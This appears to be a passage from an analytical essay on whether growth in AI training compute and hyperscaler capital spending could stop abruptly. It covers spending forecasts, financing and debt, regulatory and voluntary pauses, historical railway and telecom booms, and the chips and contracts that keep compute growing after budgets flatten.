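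The system Nesov projected for 2028 now looks unlikely to arrive on time. In January 2028, Meta's Hyperion site should have about a quarter of the computing power that his trend requires that year, though a developer could combine several sites for one run. Nesov anticipated a delay. He thought a 2-gigawatt site more likely in 2028 than the 5-gigawatt site the trend required, with 5-gigawatt sites following in 2029 to 2031. He later estimated the cost at about $50 billion per gigawatt, so $140 billion would buy less than 3 gigawatts. The largest systems may fall behind the trend before their builders run out of money, in which case growth would end more gradually than in his calculation.

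But budgets have grown faster than he assumed. In 2025, he wrote that a hyperscaler could afford capex of about $80 billion a year. Alphabet now plans to spend as much as $205 billion in 2026, according to iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*. At that rate, $140 billion is about eight months of Alphabet's capex. The $770 billion system is still too expensive for any single company, since it would cost about as much as all the hyperscalers together are spending this year.

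As with the S-curve, a higher ceiling brings only a short delay. If the cost of training systems grows 2.35x a year, doubling the ceiling postpones the stop by less than ten months.

### Few buyers and large decisions

If a hundred developers of equal size each reached their own ceiling in a different month, their total spending would level off gradually, even though each developer's growth stopped abruptly. With only a handful of buyers, the total would be much less smooth. UBS expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX to account for about 80 percent of global AI investment in 2027, according to webindia123's *AI investment to rise to USD 1.4 trillion in 2027* (2026). This concentration is unusual. According to S&P Global (2026), the same group, with Oracle in place of SpaceX, accounted for 13 percent of all capex in the S&P 500 in 2020 and 30 percent in 2025, and analysts expect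 its share to reach 52 percent by 2028.

The frontier of training compute depends on even fewer decisions, because only the largest system counts. If its owner stops expanding, the frontier stops growing that day, though the pause may not last long. A rival whose system is half as large and grows 2.4x a year catches up in nine and a half months. For the stop to last, all the leading developers must stop expanding at about the same time. This is most likely when they face the same cause, such as a shared group of lenders, a disappointment with AI that affects every product, or a law.

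New training systems also come in large steps. Nesov assumes one for each major generation of Nvidia hardware, or every two years. If costs rise 2.35x a year, each new system costs about 5.5 times as much as the last. A board could therefore take a developer from full growth to none by rejecting one project. Outsiders would find out late, because frontier spending on this path is flat between systems. Epoch AI expects a pause after Colossus 2, and for about a year a permanent stop at that size would look the same as the pause.

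These steps can be less sharp in practice, because a board can approve a system twice as large instead of 5.5 times as large, and most builders open their sites in phases. Spending can also fall gradually after an abrupt decision to stop approving new projects, because construction continues for years. Morgan Stanley reported in July 2026 that the time needed to build a data center had lengthened to three years, according to 钛媒体's *大摩：明年五大云厂资本开支1.2万亿美元*. If every company stopped starting projects tomorrow but finished those underway, capex would taper off over that period while capacity kept growing.

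### Laws and voluntary pauses

Governments can limit data center construction even when companies have the money to build. In July 2026, New York became the first US state to halt construction of large new data centers, imposing a one-year moratorium (Masoni, 2026, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). The research firm Empirical estimates that about 70 percent of US data center projects face some local resistance. A ban in one state mostly sends builders elsewhere, so many states would have to act together to stop national growth.

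A federal law could abruptly stop growth in training spending. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill, which has not become law, would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, according to the magazine Reason. It would apply to all US developers at the same time, whatever their finances, as a lasting kink in the trend requires, although developers in other countries could still move the frontier. Forecasters could see such a stop coming from the votes in Congress, but not from earlier spending growth. Companies could still buy chips to serve customers under a training ban, so training compute could stop growing while capex kept rising.

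A rule can cause a sudden drop followed by renewed growth instead of a plateau. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes to making its models more capable. They estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. In their example of a company's accounts, this share is 64 percent today, so compute for such work would fall by more than three quarters. It would then grow as fast as the company's total compute. If the total grew 2.5x a year, compute for this work would return to its old level in about 19 months.

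Developers have also stopped on their own. Sam Altman said in July 2026 that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In November, without any such incident, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment and moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects.

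*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers six weeks a long time because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But a six-week delay barely changes a developer's growth path. If its training compute grows 5x a year, the delay leaves compute about 17 percent lower on any given date than it would have been, with the same growth rate and ceiling. Competitors can keep moving the frontier in the meantime.

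The effect on capabilities is probably smaller still, because Anthropic's research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes a model in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from a waiting period before developers may use each new model for AI research. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying out, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone it by about two months.

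An open-ended pause by all the leading developers would abruptly slow training spending. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) opposes this and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He favors legislation that would slow development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after an earlier slowdown at Anthropic that the industry needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of ad hoc decisions. Such rules would make a simultaneous stop more likely and give more notice of it.

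### The near-kink in analysts' forecasts

In several financial forecasts from 2026, spending grows very fast that year and hardly at all two years later. In July, UBS expected hyperscaler capex to rise 76 percent in 2026, 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028, according to Masoni. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* charts the average of analysts' forecasts, which stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion from 2027 to 2030. The forecasts below cover different groups of companies, so their growth rates are easier to compare than their levels.

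| Forecast | 2026, billions of dollars | 2027 | 2028 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, July: hyperscalers | 673 | 841 | 892 | 25% | 6% |
| Consensus charted by Vanguard: hyperscalers | 777 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 42% | 9% |
| Morgan Stanley, July: five companies | – | 1,200 | 1,400 | – | 17% |
| UBS, November: global AI investment | 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,500 | 40% | 7% |

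Annual totals smooth out sudden changes, so growth of 25 percent in 2027 can look like a gentle transition even if growth stops abruptly. Suppose capex grew steadily at 1.76x a year until the last day of 2026 and then stayed flat. The 2027 total would still be 31 percent above that of 2026, because spending would start the year at its high December level, and the 2028 total would be the same as that of 2027. Capex would thus rise 31 percent over the two years, compared with 32.5 percent in UBS's July path. The UBS path is therefore very close to a forecast that capex stops growing around New Year's Day 2027.

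A steep S-curve with a ceiling of roughly $910 billion and a full growth rate of about 4x a year fits the same numbers about as well. But the kink is more consistent with past growth, because the S-curve implies that capex nearly tripled in 2025, whereas Vanguard's series shows it growing 1.7x.

The average in the Vanguard chart goes flat after 2027, which suggests that many analysts expect growth to stop at about the same time. If each expected it to stop in a different year, the average would level off gradually, like an S-curve. But the flat stretch may only mean that few analysts have a real view of 2029 and 2030, and the rest carry their last figure forward.

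There are good reasons to doubt the date. Empirical pointed out in July that the expected slowdown in capex doesn't match the revenue analysts expect for chipmakers and other suppliers, so either capex forecasts would have to rise again or the suppliers would need other customers. Capex forecasts have since risen. In October, the market research firm TrendForce expected nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, 60 percent more than in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. In November, UBS's chief economist put 2027 hyperscaler capex at $1.75 trillion, according to 东方财富网's *瑞银：AI基建撑起全球增长半边天* (2026). That is about twice the bank's July figure, though the two figures may not cover the same companies.

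UBS has nevertheless kept a nearly abrupt slowdown in its forecasts for global AI investment. A year earlier, in *Why the potential of AI increasingly depends on execution* (2025), it expected this spending to reach $1.3 trillion only in 2030. It now expects more than that in 2027, but still expects growth to fall to 7 percent in 2028.

For training compute, the stop could come earlier than these totals suggest, because much of the money is going into memory chips. 潘's *瑞银上调AI资本支出预测* reports a September UBS estimate that splits AI capex into memory and everything else. Spending on memory rises from $71 billion in 2025 to $367 billion in 2026 and $923 billion in 2027, mainly because of higher prices. Spending on everything else, including processors, networks and buildings, rises from $435 billion to $631 billion and then falls to $525 billion. Total AI capex would grow 45 percent in 2027,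 while non-memory spending would shrink 17 percent.

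## A fall in spending after a financing correction

After a financing correction, spending falls because part of the money came from lenders and investors who no longer want to provide it. Leaving out smaller items such as acquisitions, a company's budget has to satisfy this equation:

capex = operating cash flow + net borrowing + share sales + reserves used − payouts to shareholders

Operating cash flow is the cash a business collects from customers minus the cash cost of running it. A company that can no longer borrow or sell shares can stop its payouts and use up its reserves. After that, its capex has to fall to its operating cash flow.

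### How a build-out overshoots

Builders commit to data centers two or three years before they know what customers will pay to use them. At first they can pay for construction from profits. If demand looks strong, their capital spending grows faster than their operating cash flow, and they cover the difference by borrowing and issuing shares. Each company also plans to win customers from the others, so their plans can add up to more than the whole market.

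Part of the demand may depend on the boom itself. The Federal Reserve's November 2026 stability report, as summarized in 樊's *美联储重磅报告* (2026), describes chipmakers that guarantee the resale value of their chips so that smaller companies can borrow to buy them. Chipmakers and hyperscalers often own shares in these customers too. Sales to these companies look like outside demand, although the seller is helping to finance them.

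A correction starts when revenue disappoints or interest rates rise. Higher rates alone add fairly little to the cost of financing chips. A six-year loan for $1 billion of servers, repaid in equal installments, costs $197 million a year at 5 percent interest and $223 million at 9 percent, or 13 percent more. The same rate increase adds 37 percent to the annual payments on a 20-year loan for a building. Disappointing revenue does more damage, because lenders begin to doubt that borrowers can repay and may refuse to lend at any rate a builder could afford.

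Builders then cancel projects they haven't started but usually finish the ones underway, since a half-built data center earns nothing. The cancellations reduce the revenue of chipmakers and construction firms. Surplus chips lose resale value, which weakens the collateral behind existing loans and makes lenders even more cautious.

The size of the fall depends on how long spending has relied on outside money. In Epoch AI's trends for the hyperscalers, capex grows 70 percent a year and operating cash flow grows 23 percent, so the ratio of capex to cash flow grows by a factor of 1.70 / 1.23 = 1.38 a year. If outside funding stops t years after capex overtakes cash flow, capex has to fall by a fraction 1 − 1/1.38^t to return to the level of cash flow.

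| Years since capex overtook cash flow | Capex as a multiple of cash flow | Fall in capex if outside funding stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.38 | 28% |
| 2 | 1.91 | 48% |
| 3 | 2.64 | 62% |

Reserves would soften the fall. It would be deeper if cash flow shrank at the same time or if companies decided to pay down debt.

### Capex overtakes cash flow

Epoch AI fitted a trend to the five hyperscalers' operating cash flow, using the same filings and three-year period as its capex trend. It left new finance leases out of capex because they require little cash at signing. If both trends continue, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

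Starting the cash-flow fit earlier puts the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter, and adjusting for the seasons delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI presents the lines as simple extrapolations rather than a full forecast, because they leave out the cash that AI investment may eventually bring in.

The five companies' capex overtook their operating cash flow when expected. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $556.9 billion on capex and took in $542.9 billion of operating cash flow, according to *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026). A year earlier, their operating cash flow had exceeded capex by $143.5 billion. Capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011.

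Ehsan also gives the share of cash flow that the companies paid out to shareholders each year, which lets readers calculate the growth rates. Operating cash flow rose about 29 percent, faster than Epoch AI's trend implied, but the surplus disappeared because spending sped up and capex doubled.

The dates for single companies were less accurate. The quarterly figures below come from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure.

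| Company | Crossing date on Epoch AI's trend | Free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | – |
| Amazon | Around the time of the analysis, in 2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +18.6 |

Spending exceeded operating cash flow at Alphabet and Meta well ahead of their trends, though one quarter can mislead. A $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of stocking up on chips it sells to other companies reduced Alphabet's free cash flow, which would have been negative even without the fine. Microsoft's surplus was inflated because some outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late, which pushed spending into later quarters. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the next quarter, not far below this quarter's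 operating cash flow of $58 billion.

### Debt and new shares in 2026

By late November, Amazon had issued about $99 billion of bonds during the year, Alphabet $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each. These figures come from *Who pays for the AI revolution?* (Brill, 2026). Brill, who manages bond portfolios at the investment firm Invesco, writes that Microsoft had issued no debt, but Ehsan reports that it sold $25 billion of bonds at the end of October. Including that sale, the five companies issued about $254 billion.

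The five companies' capex exceeded their cash flow by $14 billion, but they borrowed far more than that. The rest must have gone to shareholders, older debts, stakes in other companies or reserves for 2027. They have also saved cash by cutting share buybacks 83 percent, to $13.6 billion in nine months. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling equity, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, although it still holds $82 billion in cash and securities. With reserves like these, the largest companies could keep building for some time after they became unable to sell bonds.

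Estimates of total AI borrowing are much larger and depend on what they include. The Federal Reserve counts more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing from January to October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that such debt has grown from less than 6 percent to about 31 percent of new investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies. A market estimate puts the year's total at $599 billion. EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) explains that the Federal Reserve's measure includes some private sales to large institutions but omits other private placements, so the true total is probably higher than either figure.

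The Federal Reserve found that seven large technology firms have also made more than $3 trillion of commitments that do not count as debt. Over $1 trillion is for leases that haven't started. The rest is mostly for take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity, and for guarantees that an asset will keep a certain value. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, according to Fitzgerald. These are maximum sums, not discounted for being due in the future, so adding them to the debt would exaggerate what the companies owe.

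Promises to rent data centers change who would lose money in a correction. A developer with weak credit can borrow to build a data center because a company with strong credit has promised to rent it. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the resulting debt, and the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, developers and related borrowers. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned that the opacity of such financing "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts".

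Lenders have begun to charge more. Meta has had to offer interest of more than 7 percent a year and some specialist cloud companies more than 9 percent, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026). Much of the increase comes from higher government bond yields, with the ten-year US Treasury yield now above 5.3 percent. Brill notes that investment-grade companies in general still pay less than 0.8 percentage points above the government's rate. AI borrowing may itself be raising government yields, because investors can buy a Microsoft bond instead of a Treasury.

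Brill reports that lenders also want faster repayment, more collateral and completed projects instead of construction sites. Oracle, which has $125 billion of debt and shrinking cash reserves, has already had to pay a wider margin over government bonds. Funding is getting more expensive and harder to obtain, but the largest companies have not cut orders in response. Amazon and Alphabet expect to spend significantly more in 2027.

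Brill expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow to bottom out at about −$200 billion in 2027 and turn positive by 2029. S&P Global also expects negative cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and a recovery around 2029, according to 王. Brill's forecast assumes that capex growth slows, so it shows how the funding problem would be solved if spending leveled off gradually. It offers little evidence on whether lenders would support several more years of 70 percent growth.

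Brill is also reassured that the hyperscalers' debt has grown by $365 billion since the end of 2024 while their annual EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization) has grown by $323 billion. But EBITDA leaves out the cost of chips wearing out or becoming obsolete, which is a large part of the cost of AI computing, so it makes companies that buy a lot of chips look more profitable than they are.

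Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, reports a forecast by the research firm Arete that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft will spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. The spending figure already looks too low, because the companies' guidance for 2026 plus the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald considers likely for 2027 would nearly reach it by the end of 2027.

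### AI revenue as a test of the spending

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. OpenAI's rate was close to $70 billion by late September, according to unnamed sources cited in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's was $81 billion at the end of October, according to *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026). Together, these rates come to about $150 billion a year, five times the combined rate at the start of 2026.

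These are run rates, which extrapolate a recent month or so to a full year. Anthropic's recorded revenue for the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualized. Its growth has also slowed. The run rate more than tripled in the first quarter but rose only 25 percent from the end of July to the end of October, or about 2.4x a year. Anthropic warns in its own filing that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*.

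You and Bye see two possible explanations for the surge of 2026. Coding agents may have become useful enough to cause a single burst of growth, as ChatGPT did in 2023. Or each new level of capability may open a new market, so revenue can keep growing as long as the models improve. They expect revenue to grow for a while even if progress stops, because many customers have yet to adopt what already exists.

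Operating cash flow has to grow as fast as capex to keep covering it. Suppose the five hyperscalers' capex and operating cash flow are both $750 billion in 2026, and cash flow then grows at its 23 percent trend.

| Capex growth in 2027 | Capex, billions of dollars | Cash flow on trend, billions of dollars | Gap, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 750 | 923 | None |
| 23% | 923 | 923 | 0 |
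| 40% | 1,050 | 923 | 128 |
| 70% | 1,275 | 923 | 353 |

Revenue at the AI labs closes only part of this gap, because not all of it reaches the hyperscalers. Anthropic spent about 58 percent of its third-quarter revenue on computing and infrastructure. If the two labs tripled their revenue again, they would take in another $300 billion a year and pay $174 billion of it to their suppliers at that ratio. Amazon's cloud division made an operating profit of 39 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Its cash margin is higher because depreciation is not a cash expense, so it is reasonable to assume that half of the suppliers' extra revenue becomes operating cash flow. That would be $87 billion, which covers about two thirds of the gap if capex grows 40 percent and a quarter if it grows 70 percent.

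The estimate counts some payments from the labs twice, because the 23 percent trend already includes them. It also leaves out what hyperscalers earn by selling AI services directly and using AI to improve their advertising. Still, it suggests that if AI revenue keeps tripling, capex growth of around 40 percent could nearly pay for itself, while growth of 70 percent would need a lot of outside money.

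Anthropic could meet its existing contracts with much slower growth. It has $900.9 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing. About $71 billion is due in the year to September 2027, and another $381 billion is due by the end of 2030, which averages $117 billion a year. If computing still takes 58 percent of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion of revenue a year in that later period. Its revenue would have to grow a little over 40 percent a year to reach that level by spring 2029, the middle of the period. New contracts would raise the required growth.

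Cloud companies cite their contracted sales, $677 billion in Microsoft's case, as evidence of demand. But these sales include AI labs' commitments to buy computing, which are only as reliable as the labs' ability to pay.

### British railways and US telecommunications

In the 1840s, British railway companies sold shares that investors paid for in stages. A buyer put down a deposit, often a tenth of the price, and owed the rest whenever the company called for it during construction. This let investors commit to far more railways than they could afford.

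Parliament had to approve each line, so its acts give a yearly record of the companies' plans. It authorized about £20 million of new railway capital in 1844, £59 million in 1845 and £133 million in 1846, then £39 million in 1847, £15 million in 1848 and £4 million in 1849. Share prices peaked in 1845, but construction spending rose until 1847, even though new approvals fell 70 percent that year. Economic historians put the peak in spending at about £44 million, nearly 7 percent of national income.

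In October 1847, a financial crisis drove the Bank of England's interest rate to 8 percent, and many railway shareholders struggled to pay what they owed. By the early 1850s, railway spending had fallen by roughly three quarters. Share prices fell about two thirds between 1845 and 1850. Railway building revived in the 1860s but never again took such a large share of national income.

Companies abandoned about a third of the authorized mileage, but the lines they built roughly tripled the railway network between 1843 and 1850, to about 6,000 miles. Many investors lost money and stronger companies absorbed weaker ones, but many of the routes still carry trains.

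US telecommunications companies repeated much of this pattern after Congress opened their markets to competition in 1996. New carriers borrowed heavily to lay fiber-optic cable, encouraged by claims that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. Traffic was growing extremely fast, but it was doubling only about once a year. New equipment also let each fiber carry many more signals at once, which added capacity without new cable.

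Capital spending by US telecommunications providers roughly doubled from 1997 to 2000, when it peaked at about $118 billion, according to the trade group USTelecom. By 2003 it had fallen by just over half, to about $57 billion. It then recovered slowly, and in 2022 it was about $102 billion, still below the 2000 peak even without adjusting for inflation.

Global Crossing and WorldCom both went bankrupt in 2002. Global Crossing had spent more than $10 billion on its network, and a Singaporean company bought a majority stake for $250 million. Much of the new fiber carried no traffic at first, but it lasted long enough to carry broadband and video later.

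### Where the comparison fails

According to 樊, the Federal Reserve compares the data center boom with the telecommunications boom and thinks the pace of investment may soon exceed that of the earlier boom. The Straits Times reports that, after inflation, the AI sector is on course to borrow more in 2026 than US railroad companies did in their entire nineteenth-century boom. The railroad comparison is a weak indicator of risk, since today's economy is many times larger and can support more debt.

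Rails and fiber last for decades, whereas Alphabet assumes a useful life of six years for its servers. A railway that opened ten years too early could still pay off for whoever bought it cheaply. A chip that sits idle for three years while price-performance improves 1.4x a year would compete with hardware that offers 2.7 times as much computing per dollar. Lenders to a failed AI company could therefore recover less than the railways' creditors did. However, about 35 percent of Alphabet's technical investment goes into data centers, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years and could house a later generation of chips.

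Short-lived assets also make a quick recovery in spending more likely. Telecommunications companies could use their surplus fiber for years without buying more, but owners of AI chips have to replace them within several years to keep their capacity. A glut of chips therefore cannot hold down orders for as long, provided that customers still want the computing.

The hyperscalers are also much more profitable than the companies that built the railways or the new telecommunications networks. The Federal Reserve notes that their cash flow had limited their need for debt until this year. If outside funding had stopped during the first nine months of 2026, they would have had to cut capex by only about 9 percent to keep paying dividends without drawing on their reserves.

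This protection is shrinking quickly. In *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025), the market research firm Synergy Research Group calculated that 20 large cloud and internet companies spent 16 percent of their revenue on capex. It considered this comfortable because telephone companies typically spend 16 to 18 percent. A year later, Meta spent 54 percent.

Training compute may also depend on financially weaker companies than capex does. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing and have no older business as profitable as search or online retail. If their investors withdrew, they would have to choose between training new models and serving paying customers, who bring in cash immediately. Long contracts would delay cuts to training, since a lab that has to pay for chips anyway has good reason to keep using them. But if a lab could not meet its contracts, its suppliers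 would lose expected revenue, and even hyperscalers that had borrowed very little could then reduce capex.

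## What lets compute keep growing after spending stops

Training compute can keep growing after budgets stop rising. Chips bought in earlier years keep working, and chips ordered during the boom keep arriving. A developer can also give its largest training run a bigger share of its compute, or train for longer.

Old chips and old orders lose their effect over several years, so they delay the slowdown and make it more gradual. Developers can also give a run a larger share of their compute or train for longer, but the share can't exceed 100 percent, and past a certain length a run is no longer worth extending. Growth from these two sources can continue at full speed until they reach their limits, which makes the eventual drop sharper.

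### The chips already installed

Companies buy chips every year and use them for several. If a chip works for L years, the compute stock in year t is the sum of the last L years' purchases, each at its own price-performance:

stock(t) = Σ spending(t − i) × price-performance(t − i), for i = 0 to L − 1

The stock of computing power grows each year by the amount purchased, minus the amount retired. After a boom, very few chips are old enough to retire. If the computing power of yearly purchases has been growing 2.5x a year and chips last five years, the oldest chips provide less than 2 percent of the total. So when spending goes flat, the stock still grows by about 1.8x in the first year if price-performance improves 1.4x a year. That figure is nearly the same whether chips last three years or five.

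The chip lifetime, L, matters more for how long the buffer lasts. After L years of flat spending, every working chip was bought during that period, and the stock grows only at the residual rate.

The lowest estimate of L comes from Tom's Hardware, which reported that data center GPUs may survive only one to three years of heavy use, based on an unnamed Alphabet specialist quoted by an investor on social media. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces the quotation to what looks like a paid interview service, where insiders have an incentive to sound confident. He prefers the failure records of Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. More than 95 percent of the GPUs in its best-cooled section survived three years, and over 60 percent of those in the worst positions survived six. Newer chips draw more power and could fail sooner. But the head of Amazon's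 cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, and Google says it has eight-year-old chips in constant use.

A working chip can still be too expensive to run. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that when a data center is short of power, its owner may earn more by replacing old chips with ones that do more work per watt. In Goedecke's example, a B100 draws twice as much power as an A100 and does five times as much work.

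A spending stop could lengthen or shorten chip lifetimes. Goedecke expects owners with little cash to keep running the chips they have. But if companies stopped building data centers and kept buying chips, they would eventually have to retire an old rack to power each new one.

A chip's useful life is shorter for frontier training. For five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, Epoch AI measured the time from the design's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. A chip bought two years after its design was released would therefore typically have only about two years of use in frontier training. Developers also rarely mix designs, and Epoch AI found only four models trained on more than one. Old chips therefore help the largest run mostly by taking over experiments and customer requests, which frees newer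 chips for training.

Five or six years seems a reasonable value of L for the whole stock of chips, and at most four years for the chips used in the largest training run.

Developers that rent get much less from this buffer. A renter's yearly bill pays for every chip it uses, while a hyperscaler's capex pays only for new ones. A renter with fixed-price leases and a flat bill can therefore add new chips only as old leases expire. Suppose a developer signs five-year leases and has been tripling its payments every year. The leases about to expire then make up less than 1 percent of its bill, so its compute would barely grow for several years. That is slower than the residual rate of 1.4x, which assumes that a developer can spend its whole budget at current prices. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so a flat budget would slow them sooner than it would Google.

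### Orders and leases signed before the stop

Spending itself can keep rising after companies stop making new commitments, because most payments for existing orders fall due when suppliers deliver.

The hyperscalers' backlog of data center leases, signed but not yet started, is growing very quickly. Moody's Ratings (2026) put the five companies' future payments on these leases at $71 billion at the end of 2022, $231 billion at the end of 2024 and $662 billion at the end of 2025. By November 2026 the total had reached about $1.3 trillion, according to *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026), an explainer from the investment newsletter Second Order.

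These sums cover the whole term of each lease. If the average term were ten years, $1.3 trillion would mean about $130 billion of rent a year. The start dates are also spread over many years, with Oracle's leases beginning by its 2029 fiscal year, Microsoft's by fiscal 2034 and Meta's by 2036. A lease usually secures a building and its power supply, which are the slowest part of an expansion, but not the chips. A company paying rent on an empty building has a strong reason to fill it, but someone still has to pay for the hardware.

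The five hyperscalers, Nvidia and Broadcom have also committed to buy $1.7 trillion of chips, memory, networking gear and similar goods, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). That is more than two years of hyperscaler capex at the 2026 rate. The total probably overstates how much hardware is still to come, because Nvidia and Broadcom order parts for chips that the hyperscalers have also ordered, and buyers might renegotiate.

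Deliveries of compute can continue after a deal is signed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion debt package for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Even if lenders refused all new deals, this one would still add compute until around the second half of 2027. After that, the lease would keep those chips available but add no more.

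Whether a developer could back out depends on its contracts. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) sorts the two labs' computing contracts by their cancellation terms. It counts the contracts at face value and excludes most data center leases.

| Cancellation terms | Anthropic, billions of dollars | OpenAI, billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cancelable | 442 | None known |
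| Partly cancelable | 218 | 42 |
| Not disclosed or not classified | 12 | 688 |
| Total | 672 | 730 |

The difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is mostly in what they have disclosed, since Anthropic has published a prospectus and OpenAI hasn't. Anthropic can leave its non-cancelable contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It owes the three at least $276 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as they deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). A construction delay would therefore postpone both the compute and the payments.

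Some of Anthropic's nearest-term capacity is the least secure. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end Anthropic's two agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one and March for the other. At full delivery, the agreements cost about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic expects to pay about $46 billion for its longer-term arrangements in the year to September 2027. Another $214 billion of commitments either depends on conditions such as a supplier's financing or permits, or carries a termination right, and nearly all of it falls due after September 2027. If SpaceX withdrew its chips, the world's compute stock would not shrink, but Anthropic could lose capacity before replacements arrived.

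If Anthropic signed nothing more, its existing contracts would still raise its yearly bill by about 27 percent a year between 2027 and 2029, judging by the payment schedule in its prospectus. That is far below its recent growth of 4x a year. Amodei has said that the company bases its commitments on a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Revenue is the weak point, because about 80 percent of it in the first half of 2026 came from companies that pay by usage, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

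Across the industry, this buffer probably lasts two to three years, about as long as a large site takes to build. It mainly delays the drop, but it can also deepen a financing correction, because a company with fixed payments and falling income can only cut spending it hasn't yet committed to.

### A larger share for the largest run

A developer with a frozen budget can still enlarge its biggest training run by taking compute from something else. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. The research half includes much more than final training runs. In 2024, OpenAI used most of its compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025). Anthropic spends a larger share on research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports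 that serving customers took less than a third of the company's computing bill in the first half of 2026.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. In 100 days at 40 percent utilization, those chips could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, 12 times as much as the largest training run with a public estimate, xAI's Grok 4. If OpenAI kept half its chips for customers, it could still do a run six times as large as Grok 4's. Training compute has recently grown 5x a year, and at that rate a sixfold increase is only 1.1 years of growth.

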